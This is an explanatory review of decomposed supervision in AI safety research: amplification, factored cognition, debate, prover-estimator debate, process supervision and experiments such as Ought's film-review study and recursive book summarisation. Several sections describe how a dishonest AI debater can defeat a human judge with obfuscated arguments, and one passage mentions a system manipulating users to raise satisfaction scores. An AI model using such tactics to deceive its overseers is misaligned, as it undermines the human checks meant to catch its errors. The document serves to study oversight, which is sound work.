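# Does supervising the parts of a task produce competence on the whole?

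## What decomposed supervision is and what it assumes

Decomposed supervision means giving an AI system its training signal, or checking its work, on the parts of a task rather than on the finished whole. Researchers in AI safety proposed it for tasks that no person can judge all at once, because the work is too long to read or requires knowledge the person lacks. For example, someone may well be able to tell whether the estimate of track costs in a thousand-page city transit plan is sound, even if they cannot tell whether the plan reaches the right conclusion. Proponents hope that enough such judgments add up to supervision of the whole plan.

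A much smaller task will serve as the running example: "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" King George III issued the proclamation, and he died in 1820. The task has two parts, "who issued it?" and "when did George III die?". It also has a composition rule, the procedure that turns answers to the parts into an answer to the whole. Here the rule is to take the name from the first answer, put it into the second question, and report the year. Nobody needs help judging this question, but it is a useful example because all its components are easy to see, and even here it is possible to get one right and another wrong.

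### Tasks that people cannot judge whole

To train a machine-learning system, developers need some way of evaluating what it does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that evaluation comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Other tasks, such as designing a transit system, are what the paper calls "beyond human scale". One person cannot design the system or take in enough of the material to judge another's attempt, and the city's experience would show whether the design worked about ten years too late. For such tasks, developers often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that correlates with the real aim. User-reported satisfaction may be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, until a system optimises for it so hard that it raises reported satisfaction by manipulating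 users as well as by serving them.

Length and difficulty are separate obstacles to supervision. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute focus on difficulty. They describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment goes systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. One remedy they consider is splitting such a task into subtasks that are easier to supervise. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) are more concerned with quantity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and reviewers may have more than they can check long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand.

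Research on these problems is called scalable oversight. It still consists mostly of proposals and experiments, and Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading lab using its protocols in production.

### How a model learns from a training signal

Most of the systems in this literature are language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train them to predict very large amounts of text (pretraining), then train them further for particular purposes. Two methods of further training recur in the literature.

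In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives an input and a target output, and training adjusts the network's weights to make that target more probable. For an input x and target tokens y₁, …, yₙ, training raises the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all the target tokens. In the running example, x is the question about the proclamation, and the target could be just "1820". Somebody has to supply the target. If they assemble the target for a whole task from answers to its parts, it is a composed label.

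Reinforcement learning from a final reward needs only a score for each finished attempt, not a written target. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version. The model writes 96 attempts at each problem, a program discards those with a wrong final answer, the model is fine-tuned on the rest, and the cycle repeats. An attempt at the proclamation question is kept if it ends in "1820", regardless of the steps before it.

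A model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. An example is "George III issued the proclamation. George III died in 1820. So the answer is 1820." Writing the steps lets the model record one result before it needs the next, and lets a person inspect them. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on these steps. A chain that credited the proclamation to the king's son Edward, Duke of Kent, who was born four years after it was issued, would still earn full marks because the duke also died in 1820.

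The training distribution is the range of inputs a model is trained on, together with how often each kind appears. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that models tend to give meaningful predictions only on inputs from that distribution. This matters for parts because a model may have seen "when did George III die?" many times as a separate question but never as a step in a longer problem, where the name comes from the model's own earlier work. Coverage is how well the training examples include such situations.

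Even good coverage does not determine which solution a network learns. Suppose the training data hold a thousand questions of the proclamation's form, each with the right year. A network could fit them all by finding each document's issuer and then looking up when that person died, or by storing a thousand pairs of document and year. The data fit both solutions equally well, so the result depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. The difference shows only when the network is asked about a document outside the thousand. Answering correctly, when the model knows both of the facts involved but has never seen them joined, is compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of components that were learned in other combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement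 Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability is desirable because limited training data cannot cover the unlimited range of problems people bring.

### What the main schemes supervise

Factored cognition is more a conjecture about thinking than a training method. It holds that hard reasoning divides into small, mostly independent pieces, each of which someone can do with little context. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, starts with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, but you can give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who have fifteen minutes each. Then each copy gets 100 helpers too. Ought's 2018 talk, also titled *Factored Cognition*, describes the setup. Each question has its own workspace, where a person can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. Other people answer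 the subquestions, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces. For example, a person might ask who issued a proclamation, get the answer "George III", and then send "When did George III die?" to someone who has never heard of the proclamation. Supervision here applies to individual decisions about what to ask and what to reply.

In iterated amplification, as proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a question into subquestions, puts them to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, and the improved model helps in the next round. The person supervises the splitting and combining, while the model gets a label for the whole question. The model need not follow the steps that led to the answer, and the researchers expect that it often will not. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt,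 Kumar and colleagues, 2019) makes explicit that the label only approximates the correct answer. The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. It also needs training questions broad enough to cover the subquestions, since the same model has to answer those.

Debate leaves the choice of parts to an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Say one system answers 1820 and the other answers 1830, the year George IV died. They soon disagree only about which George reigned in 1763, so the judge has only that to look up. All the possible arguments about a question form a tree too big to show anyone, and a debate shows the judge one path through it. The method assumes that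 lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

Recursive reward modeling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, divides the evaluation of a task but not the task itself. A reward model is a network that learns from a user's feedback to score outcomes, and its scores are the reward for training an agent. When an outcome is too hard for the user to assess, agents trained the same way on narrower tasks help. If an agent writes fantasy novels, for example, reading every draft would take the user far too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and another follows how the characters develop. The user then judges the novel from their reports. People supervise the helpers' narrow tasks and the combined evaluation. The list of aspects to evaluate has to be complete, because the novelist agent may push any omitted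 aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the helpers' mistakes grow from one round to the next.

Process supervision gives a training signal on the individual steps of a solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines its counterpart, outcome supervision, as revealing only the total reward for a complete attempt. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each line of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and trained a reward model to predict the labels. The score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so two steps at 0.9 each give 0.81. This is itself a composition rule, since it combines judgments of the steps into a judgment of the whole. Unlike the participants in Ought's experiments, who worked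 in isolation, these labelers saw each step in the context of the solution. Process supervision is appealing for safety because it directly rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. But it requires steps that people can label, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such labels.

### Four questions that often run together

It is easy to slide from "people can check the pieces" to "the result is sound". Between the two lie four questions with separate answers:

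1. Can people split the task into pieces that they can check?
2. Does a model trained on assembled answers learn the whole?
3. Does a model trained on the parts alone manage the whole?
4. Do acceptable parts make an acceptable whole?

The proclamation question is easy to split. *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives three requirements for a good split. The pieces must divide further where necessary, people must be able to work on them independently, and the results must combine. Even the proclamation question needs a little care to meet the second requirement, because a stranger can't answer "When did he die?" until somebody has waited for the name and written it in. Other tasks are harder to split. Ought's example is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts over weeks of easier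 exercises, and it is unclear how a crowd of people with fifteen minutes each could solve the problem without that preparation. Experiments with human participants have since tested such doubts.

Even when the split is perfect and every composed label is correct, a model can still fail to learn the whole. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, using questions built like the one about the proclamation. They fine-tuned several language models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs of these facts, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For another 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts. The models did well on the combined questions for those 243 pairs when they could reason step by step. When they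 had to answer at once, they scored no better than chance, though they recalled the separate facts perfectly. So the answer to question 1 was yes, and the answer to question 2 depended on whether the model could write anything down first. This limit isn't fixed, since the immediate answers were correct much more often when the model had learned one of the two facts in pretraining, or when both facts had appeared in the same training document.

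Question 3 concerns training without labels for the composed tasks. Training on parts alone is attractive because rewards are easier to design for small tasks. But a model could learn thousands of answers each to "who issued this document?" and "when did this person die?" without ever having to use its own answer to the first question in the second. He et al. found that training on single operations did not reliably transfer to sequences of them, whereas training on the sequences improved both. Their sequences came with true final answers, which are not available for tasks beyond human scale, so the result is a yes to question 2 only under favourable conditions. Even if the answer to question 3 is no, the larger system could still work, because a program around the model could ask who issued the proclamation, paste the reply into the next question and ask that, so the model would not need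 to combine the steps itself.

Such a program raises question 4, which is more about checking than learning. Suppose the reply to "who issued it?" is "King George". A checker passes this because it is true. The program's next question is when King George died, and the reply is 1760. Another checker passes this because it is true of George II. The final answer is then 1760, three years before the proclamation. Neither checker saw the complete question, which would have made the error obvious.

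The failure can also occur without an ambiguous name. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) describes a dinner-booking agent whose steps are each harmless, but which reserves a table at every restaurant anyone likes if it runs them in the wrong order. The paper's own proposal assumes that well-behaved parts generalise to well-behaved wholes. Bowkis and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a safety assessment combines many research results, each correct within its stated uncertainty. If the results share an assumption, they can all be wrong together, and an assessor who counts them as independent will conclude that a model is safe with far more confidence than the evidence allows.

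## Whether a question can be split and its pieces checked

Supervising a task in pieces works only if people who see just one piece can judge it, and if their combined judgments give the right verdict on the whole. Researchers can test both conditions without training a model. Ought did so in January 2020 with volunteers and contractors who each did part of the reasoning.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

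Ought used 51 reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read each review in full and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false. The expert then used the review to argue for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked out quotations that undermined the argument.

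Each argument came in three versions. Depth 0 was the bare claim. Depth 1 added quotations for and against it. Depth 2 supported the claim with subclaims, each with its own quotations, so an average argument had about four steps to judge.

Participants saw one step of an argument and never the review itself. Some read a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all its subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers used a chosen percentile of their estimates as the step's score. An argument passed only if every step scored above a threshold.

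Participants could not tell true claims from false ones by reading the claims alone. They gave both true and false claims a median probability of 50%, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. For the results below, Ought set the percentile and threshold separately for each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

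| | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 42% | 91% | 69% |

At depth 2 that means accepting 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. People who never saw the whole could therefore catch some bad arguments, but the evidence is fragile. Ought picked the settings after seeing the data, which can raise the score to 55% even when the judgments contain no information, as it did at depth 0. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, the depth-2 verdicts were right only 55% of the time. Depth 2 also did not clearly beat depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read. This is a difficulty for factored cognition, which needs deeper trees to settle questions that shallow ones can't.

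The false claims that the judges accepted are more informative than the averages. Judges accepted nine under an intermediate setting, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim held that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. They all sound relevant, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The second expert could see this but couldn't tell the judges, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the expert couldn't quote something the review left out.

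Another claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who had read the review would have known that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters of text and a rebuttal could hold about 200. The same limit affected true claims. Of the twelve that failed, six had evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree, as when a whole paragraph conveys a reviewer's admiration but no single sentence expresses it.

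Some of these failures look fixable. Ought proposed letting the second expert write objections in their own words, and an objection such as "one of them has finished college" would probably have refuted the high-school claim. But the test was easier than real use would be, because the texts were a page long and Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited a depth-2 argument.

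### Flaws that nobody can locate

Ought's second expert knew what was wrong, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which nobody does. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. For instance, when debaters made true statements with a misleading implication, the new rules let opponents contest the implication. When debaters changed the meaning of a word halfway through, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to say what the word meant. One tactic, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument, still worked after all the rule changes.

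Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors, which is the hard problem. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range in two, and the honest debater still can't say which statement is false.

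This works outside number theory too. Someone can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then arguing "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't, but each looks about 50% likely to be true. Defending both in the same way, with new statements, gives four claims, of which exactly one is still false and each looks 75% likely. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each looks 99.9% likely.

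A long honest argument can look the same from outside. Take three arguments of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and suppose that the best available estimate for any single step is about 99.9%:

- In the first, the steps can fail independently. The chance that all of them hold is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%.
- In the second, exactly one step is false and could be anywhere. The argument is certainly unsound.
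- In the third, every step is true, and the missing 0.1% is only the judge's caution. The argument is sound.

The judge has the same opinion of the individual steps in all three arguments. To be 99% sure of the first argument, the judge would need to be about 99.999% sure of each step, and people can't reliably tell that from 99.9%. Spot checks don't help much either. Suppose the judge is undecided between the second argument and the third, and checks 100 steps at random. If the argument contains the false step, the judge has only a 10% chance of finding it. If all 100 steps are fine, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to about 53%.

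According to Barnes and Christiano, the RSA example would not fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a primality test is much easier than finding factors, so failing to find a mistake in the test is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. In their physics debates, the honest debater had no such difference to point to. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the problems they studied, which involved icebergs, toy trains and a ball on a string, and the honest arguments also grew long and fragile. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each when less than half expanded, and the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence in a claim to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from a few experts in one subject, and Barnes says they did not systematically test whether other physicists could find the flaws in the arguments.

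If the problem is general, a judge can trust an argument split into parts only when it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. The problem also affects iterated amplification, which has no dishonest opponent. Barnes explains in the discussion below the post that it arises there when a question is split into parts that include questions the model can't answer. For example, a person asks whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X, and the model guesses "no", then guesses "no" again for the range above. The person correctly combines these answers into the false conclusion "it is prime", and the model then trains on that. Someone would have to expand the whole tree of questions to tell it from one with good answers.

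One possible solution is to make the first debater write down every step in advance, so that the opponent only has to point to a mistake and the judge only has to check that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may take too many steps. A standard assumption in computer science (the extended Church-Turing thesis) holds that one kind of computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, then an AI's reasoning can in principle be rewritten in steps that people can judge. But a polynomial slowdown can still be large. If it is cubic, 1,000 steps of the AI's reasoning become a billion human-sized ones. Debate was supposed to avoid writing them all out by splitting the argument gradually, and only where the debaters disagree, but obfuscated arguments undermine that process.

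The same work explores a partial remedy. The second debater invents a similar subproblem to which it secretly knows the answer, and challenges the first to solve it. With RSA-2048, it could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask in which range the smaller one lies. If the first debater can't answer, it has no good reason to be confident about the original ranges. The remedy depends on being able to make up such problems, which is possible for only some kinds of question.

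### Prover-estimator debate

A more developed answer comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their scheme the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each piece is to be wrong. The two AI systems have different jobs, and a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the two agree.
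2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The composition rule turns these into an implied probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
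5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that as the claim.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to the estimator's error there.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the RSA-2048 example, suppose the prover claims that the number is prime and splits this claim into ten subclaims, each stating that the smallest factor is not in a certain range. The estimator, having run the quick test, answers that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. This is consistent with its earlier verdict that the number is not prime, so the prover gains nothing in that round. Suppose the prover then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If a judge could immediately determine whether that subclaim was true, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time,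 for an average of zero. The prover can't do better because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

But the estimator could use the same trick against an honest prover. Given ten true subclaims that must all hold, a dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. This denies the whole claim, though the estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need to assume that the argument is ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated, then the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

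A small ρ means that errors in the parts do little damage. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective. Overturning that majority would require flipping a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, but the majority verdict is certainly wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims, one false subclaim in a random place is enough to make it wrong, so ρ is q. The 1,000-step argument above, checked in one round, has a ρ of 1,000.

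The scheme has two proven guarantees. First, if the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a stable way of splitting the question, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator by being honest, where d is the number of levels. Second, for any prover, some estimator with only modestly more computing power can hold the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of the time its initial answer is correct. The second guarantee does not require stability. The prover therefore does no better by lying, even when the argument is obfuscated, but the scheme also rejects true claims whose only available arguments are unstable.

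Stability also determines how much training is needed. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, an opponent who picks branches at random finds a single flaw in one debate out of 1,000. If ρ is 2, a useful signal appears after about eight debates. If every subclaim has to hold, ρ is 10 and the advantage over random picking disappears. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but doesn't give a usable way to find one, because the procedure for constructing it requires knowing the true answers.

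The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main proof contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project later, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the original version to other alignment researchers. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but did not see it as a substantial reason to change one's mind about obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the difficulty was recognising the honest arguments. A judge who wants only to avoid being fooled can reject everything long and fragile. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, thought that most people who knew about the problem should be more encouraged than Barnes was, presumably because they had feared that a dishonest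 debater would win. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

The mathematics supports her on this point. A proof in which every step matters is as unstable under the corrected definition as under the old one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending such proofs to a computer proof checker instead. The scheme adds a reason for a prover to look for several independent lines of evidence, if there are any. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better that way. Nobody has measured how often important questions have such evidence, and people may not be good at telling whether three pieces of evidence are really independent.

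The one attempt to train language models in this way, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's rewards stayed near or below zero, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't translate into something models can learn by gradient descent. Their experiment is too small to establish this, because a prover that can't write relevant subclaims can't show whether the incentives work. They also did not test obfuscated arguments.

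### Whether hard thinking comes in pieces

All of this assumes that a suitable set of pieces exists, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagines a large supply of helpers who each live for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to understand algebra by evening. He considers whether they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing the full table of them. The helpers don't live long enough to learn calculus, and no everyday picture would convey the idea without it. Yudkowsky argues that they could invent the method only by mechanically carrying out the steps of some larger program that none of them understands.

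Yudkowsky also argues from this, as a point about safety, that the good intentions of a thousand clerks have no influence on a plan that none of them can see. He compares them to the person in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. That person can't use the replies to order the food they like.

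Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the text, accepts that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He hopes that systems become dangerous through particular optimization pressures, and that helpers can be combined without introducing such pressures. He calls for experiments on simple tasks to test whether the work can be divided at all. In the comments, he asks a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist who thinks for a year. The sceptic grants that they probably could, but doesn't believe that even ten million people working ten-minute shifts could do what one scientist does in a week.

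Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to catch up on earlier work. If absorbing earlier scientists' work takes two days, someone with a week has five days left for new work, but someone with ten minutes has no time left, and adding more people doesn't change that. Yudkowsky's example is persuasive because calculus takes longer than a day to learn. It would be less persuasive if nobody had to absorb the whole subject. Christiano proposes dividing the work this way, so that each person handles one part of a theory and they exchange questions. Whether that is possible depends on the subject, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano shows whether it is possible for Hessian-free optimization.

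One test of a proper subproblem is whether someone can use its answer without holding much of it in mind at once. "Who issued the proclamation?" passes because the rest of the task needs only a name. "Read the first half of the textbook" fails, although it is progress towards the exercise in the middle, because a reader can't write what they gain from it on a card and hand it to the next person. A good split leaves most of the work inside the subproblems and passes on only answers that are easy to use. These answers can be long. Two sorted halves of a very long list are easy to merge because each step only compares the next item from each half. In practice, people often can't see where a problem divides until they have thought about it for a long time as a whole.

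Even when answers are short, splitting a question may lose the problems an expert would raise without being asked. An experienced programmer who hears that some code will run the same on two operating systems may interrupt to ask about file names. Someone who answers one question and leaves has no chance to interrupt, and nobody else knows there was anything to ask. Ought's high-school activists are a small example, since a reader of the full review would have objected as soon as "high-school" came up. A scheme can reduce the problem by giving people more context or letting them raise objections, but every addition makes the pieces larger.

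Creative ideas pose a different difficulty, since they often arrive without any steps leading up to them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's challenge, Christiano suggests replacing the flash of insight with a search that generates many proposals and evaluates each one. Then only the evaluation has to divide into checkable pieces. He warns that a powerful search may find a proposal that exploits a weakness in the evaluation instead of a good idea. The problem may be easier to solve for evaluation, since checking an idea is often easier than producing one, but obfuscated arguments can arise there too.

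Knowledge that people or models gain from seeing many examples is the hardest to split and check. Barnes and Christiano distinguish it from knowledge that comes from reasoning in steps, and think debate is suited mainly to the second kind. A physicist who has worked through hundreds of problems may drop an approach because it feels as if it will get messy. That feeling can be excellent evidence, even though the physicist may have no reasoning to show a judge. Barnes cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing a translated sentence. Its grounds for choosing one word over another are spread across all the text it was trained on.

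The model's choice is a computation, and any computation can be cut into small steps, but these steps are multiplications and additions. A person who checked every one would know that the arithmetic was correct but not whether the translation was right.

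## Training on answers assembled from parts

People who can split a task and check its pieces can assemble an answer to the whole. Doing this for every new question would be slow, so iterated amplification and its successors train a model to give the assembled answers (composed labels) directly. This can go wrong if the model fails to learn from good labels or learns bad ones.

### Iterated amplification on small problems

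Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems. One uses a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 elements to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. The model is given the rule and has to say where an element ends up after, for example, 13 applications. A decomposer splits this question by asking where the element ends up after 6 applications, then where that result ends up after another 6. It then looks up where one more application leads. Each question about 6 applications splits into two about 3, which the decomposer can answer by looking up single applications.

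The training involves three participants. X is the model that should learn to answer whole questions. H is the decomposer, who would ideally be a person. H′ is a second network that learns to imitate H, so that H doesn't have to split millions of questions. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question and asks a subquestion, X answers it, and they repeat this a fixed number of times. H then gives a final answer. The program records everything H asked and concluded.
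2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help. Each question and its assembled answer become a training example.
4. X trains on these examples by supervised learning.

X starts with random answers, so it first learns to answer the questions that H′ can answer without its help. In the permutation problem, these concern two or three applications of the rule. Once X can answer them, H′ can use X to answer questions about four to seven applications, and X learns to answer those next. Each level loses some accuracy, because an assembled answer depends on several of X's answers being right and X imitates the assembled answers imperfectly. The program made the problems larger only when X matched at least 85% of its labels.

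Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised learning from the true answers. X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. Training took about twice as much computation per question. Each label required 3 to 10 calls to X and H′, but X trained on it about ten times, so making the labels took about as much computation as learning from them. H answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of true answers. The efficiency argument for amplification is that learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it.

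In these experiments, H was a short hand-written program whose lookups were always correct. The results show that training can remain stable without true answers to whole questions when somebody already knows a good way to split those questions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting, and they did not test whether people could provide them.

### Summaries of whole books

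Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a messier task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, with an average length of more than 100,000 words. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until one summary remained. People wrote example summaries or chose the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just read, which might itself consist of summaries. This made supervision much faster, as reading and summarising a whole book took a person about 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

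For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and scored summaries of them from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. On average, its summaries were still much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the smaller tasks at any level, because they accumulated errors from every level.

Some of these errors came from splitting books into sections. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Small signs of growing love or resentment can also be lost, because each is too minor for a section summary even if together they are a main theme of the book. A person who checks the section summaries one by one may not see these omissions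 as mistakes.

Wu and colleagues did not take the last step of amplification, training one model to go straight from a book to its summary, which would have required a model that could read a whole book. Their results therefore show how good the assembled answers were, but not what a model would learn from training on them. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, found that the lost context can be partly restored. Merging summaries can amplify invented details, but their summaries became more faithful when the model also received relevant passages from the original at each merge. Novels also no longer need to be split. In *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models summarised 150 novels from the full text, the longest of which had 488,101 tokens.

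### Labels made from the model's own answers

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied more systematically when composed labels keep improving a model and when they stop. Their method is close to iterated amplification, but it has no H to imitate, because every problem comes with its decomposition:

1. Train a model on small problems with correct answers.
2. Take larger problems and have the model answer their parts, following the supplied decomposition.
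3. Combine these answers into a label for the whole problem, usually with a fixed rule.
4. Discard labels that fail a filter. The filter can use the structure of the problem or the model's answers, but not the true answer to the whole.
5. Train the model on the whole problems with the remaining labels, along with some of the original small problems, then return to step 2 with larger problems.

The natural alternative is direct self-labelling, in which the model answers the larger problem in one go and then trains on its own answer. This can work well. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a small network that could add numbers of up to 16 digits. They had it label 17-digit sums, trained it on those labels, and continued one digit at a time until it could add 100-digit numbers almost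 perfectly. They wrote the numbers backwards so that carries moved in the direction of writing, which makes addition easier for a network. In multiplication and maze problems, wrong labels accumulated and training failed unless the researchers removed bad labels using majority votes or checks on length.

Shin and colleagues compared both kinds of label on three tasks, using networks with 14.2 million parameters:

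- In grid navigation, the network writes a route from a start to a goal as a series of moves. It first learns single rooms. Larger grids join several rooms by corridors, and the rule joins the routes through the rooms by adding the corridor moves. Twelve rounds of training extend the grids to 13 rooms.
- In addition, the network first learns numbers of 3 to 7 digits in the usual order. The rule cuts longer numbers into blocks, adds matching blocks and writes the sums side by side. Eight rounds extend the numbers to 23 digits.
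- In longest run, the network reads a string of digits and reports which digit repeats most often in a row, and how many times. The rule takes the longer of the runs found in two shorter strings. Eight rounds extend the strings from 10 digits to 83.

After training, the network had to answer the whole problem without a decomposition. The table shows its average accuracy on problems larger than those in its initial training.

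| | Before the rounds | Direct self-labels | Composed labels, no filter | Composed labels, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids of 2–13 rooms | 0% | 0% | 80.9% | not needed |
| Sums of 8–23 digits | 0% | 0% | 33.5% | 93.7% |
| Strings of 11–83 digits | 59.8% | 75.9% | 97.0% | 97.6% |

Shin and colleagues also tested direct self-labelling with the slower schedule and answer-length check used by Lee and colleagues, because its zeros in addition might seem to contradict Lee and colleagues' results. Starting from networks that were accurate up to eight digits, direct self-labelling reached nine digits in the first round and got no further in 16 rounds. The network's answers to ten-digit sums were mostly wrong but had the right length, so the check did not remove them. With composed labels, networks with the same starting point reached 23 digits in eight rounds. Direct self-labelling works only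 if the network can already handle problems slightly larger than those it has learned, whereas composed labels require it to handle only the smaller problems.

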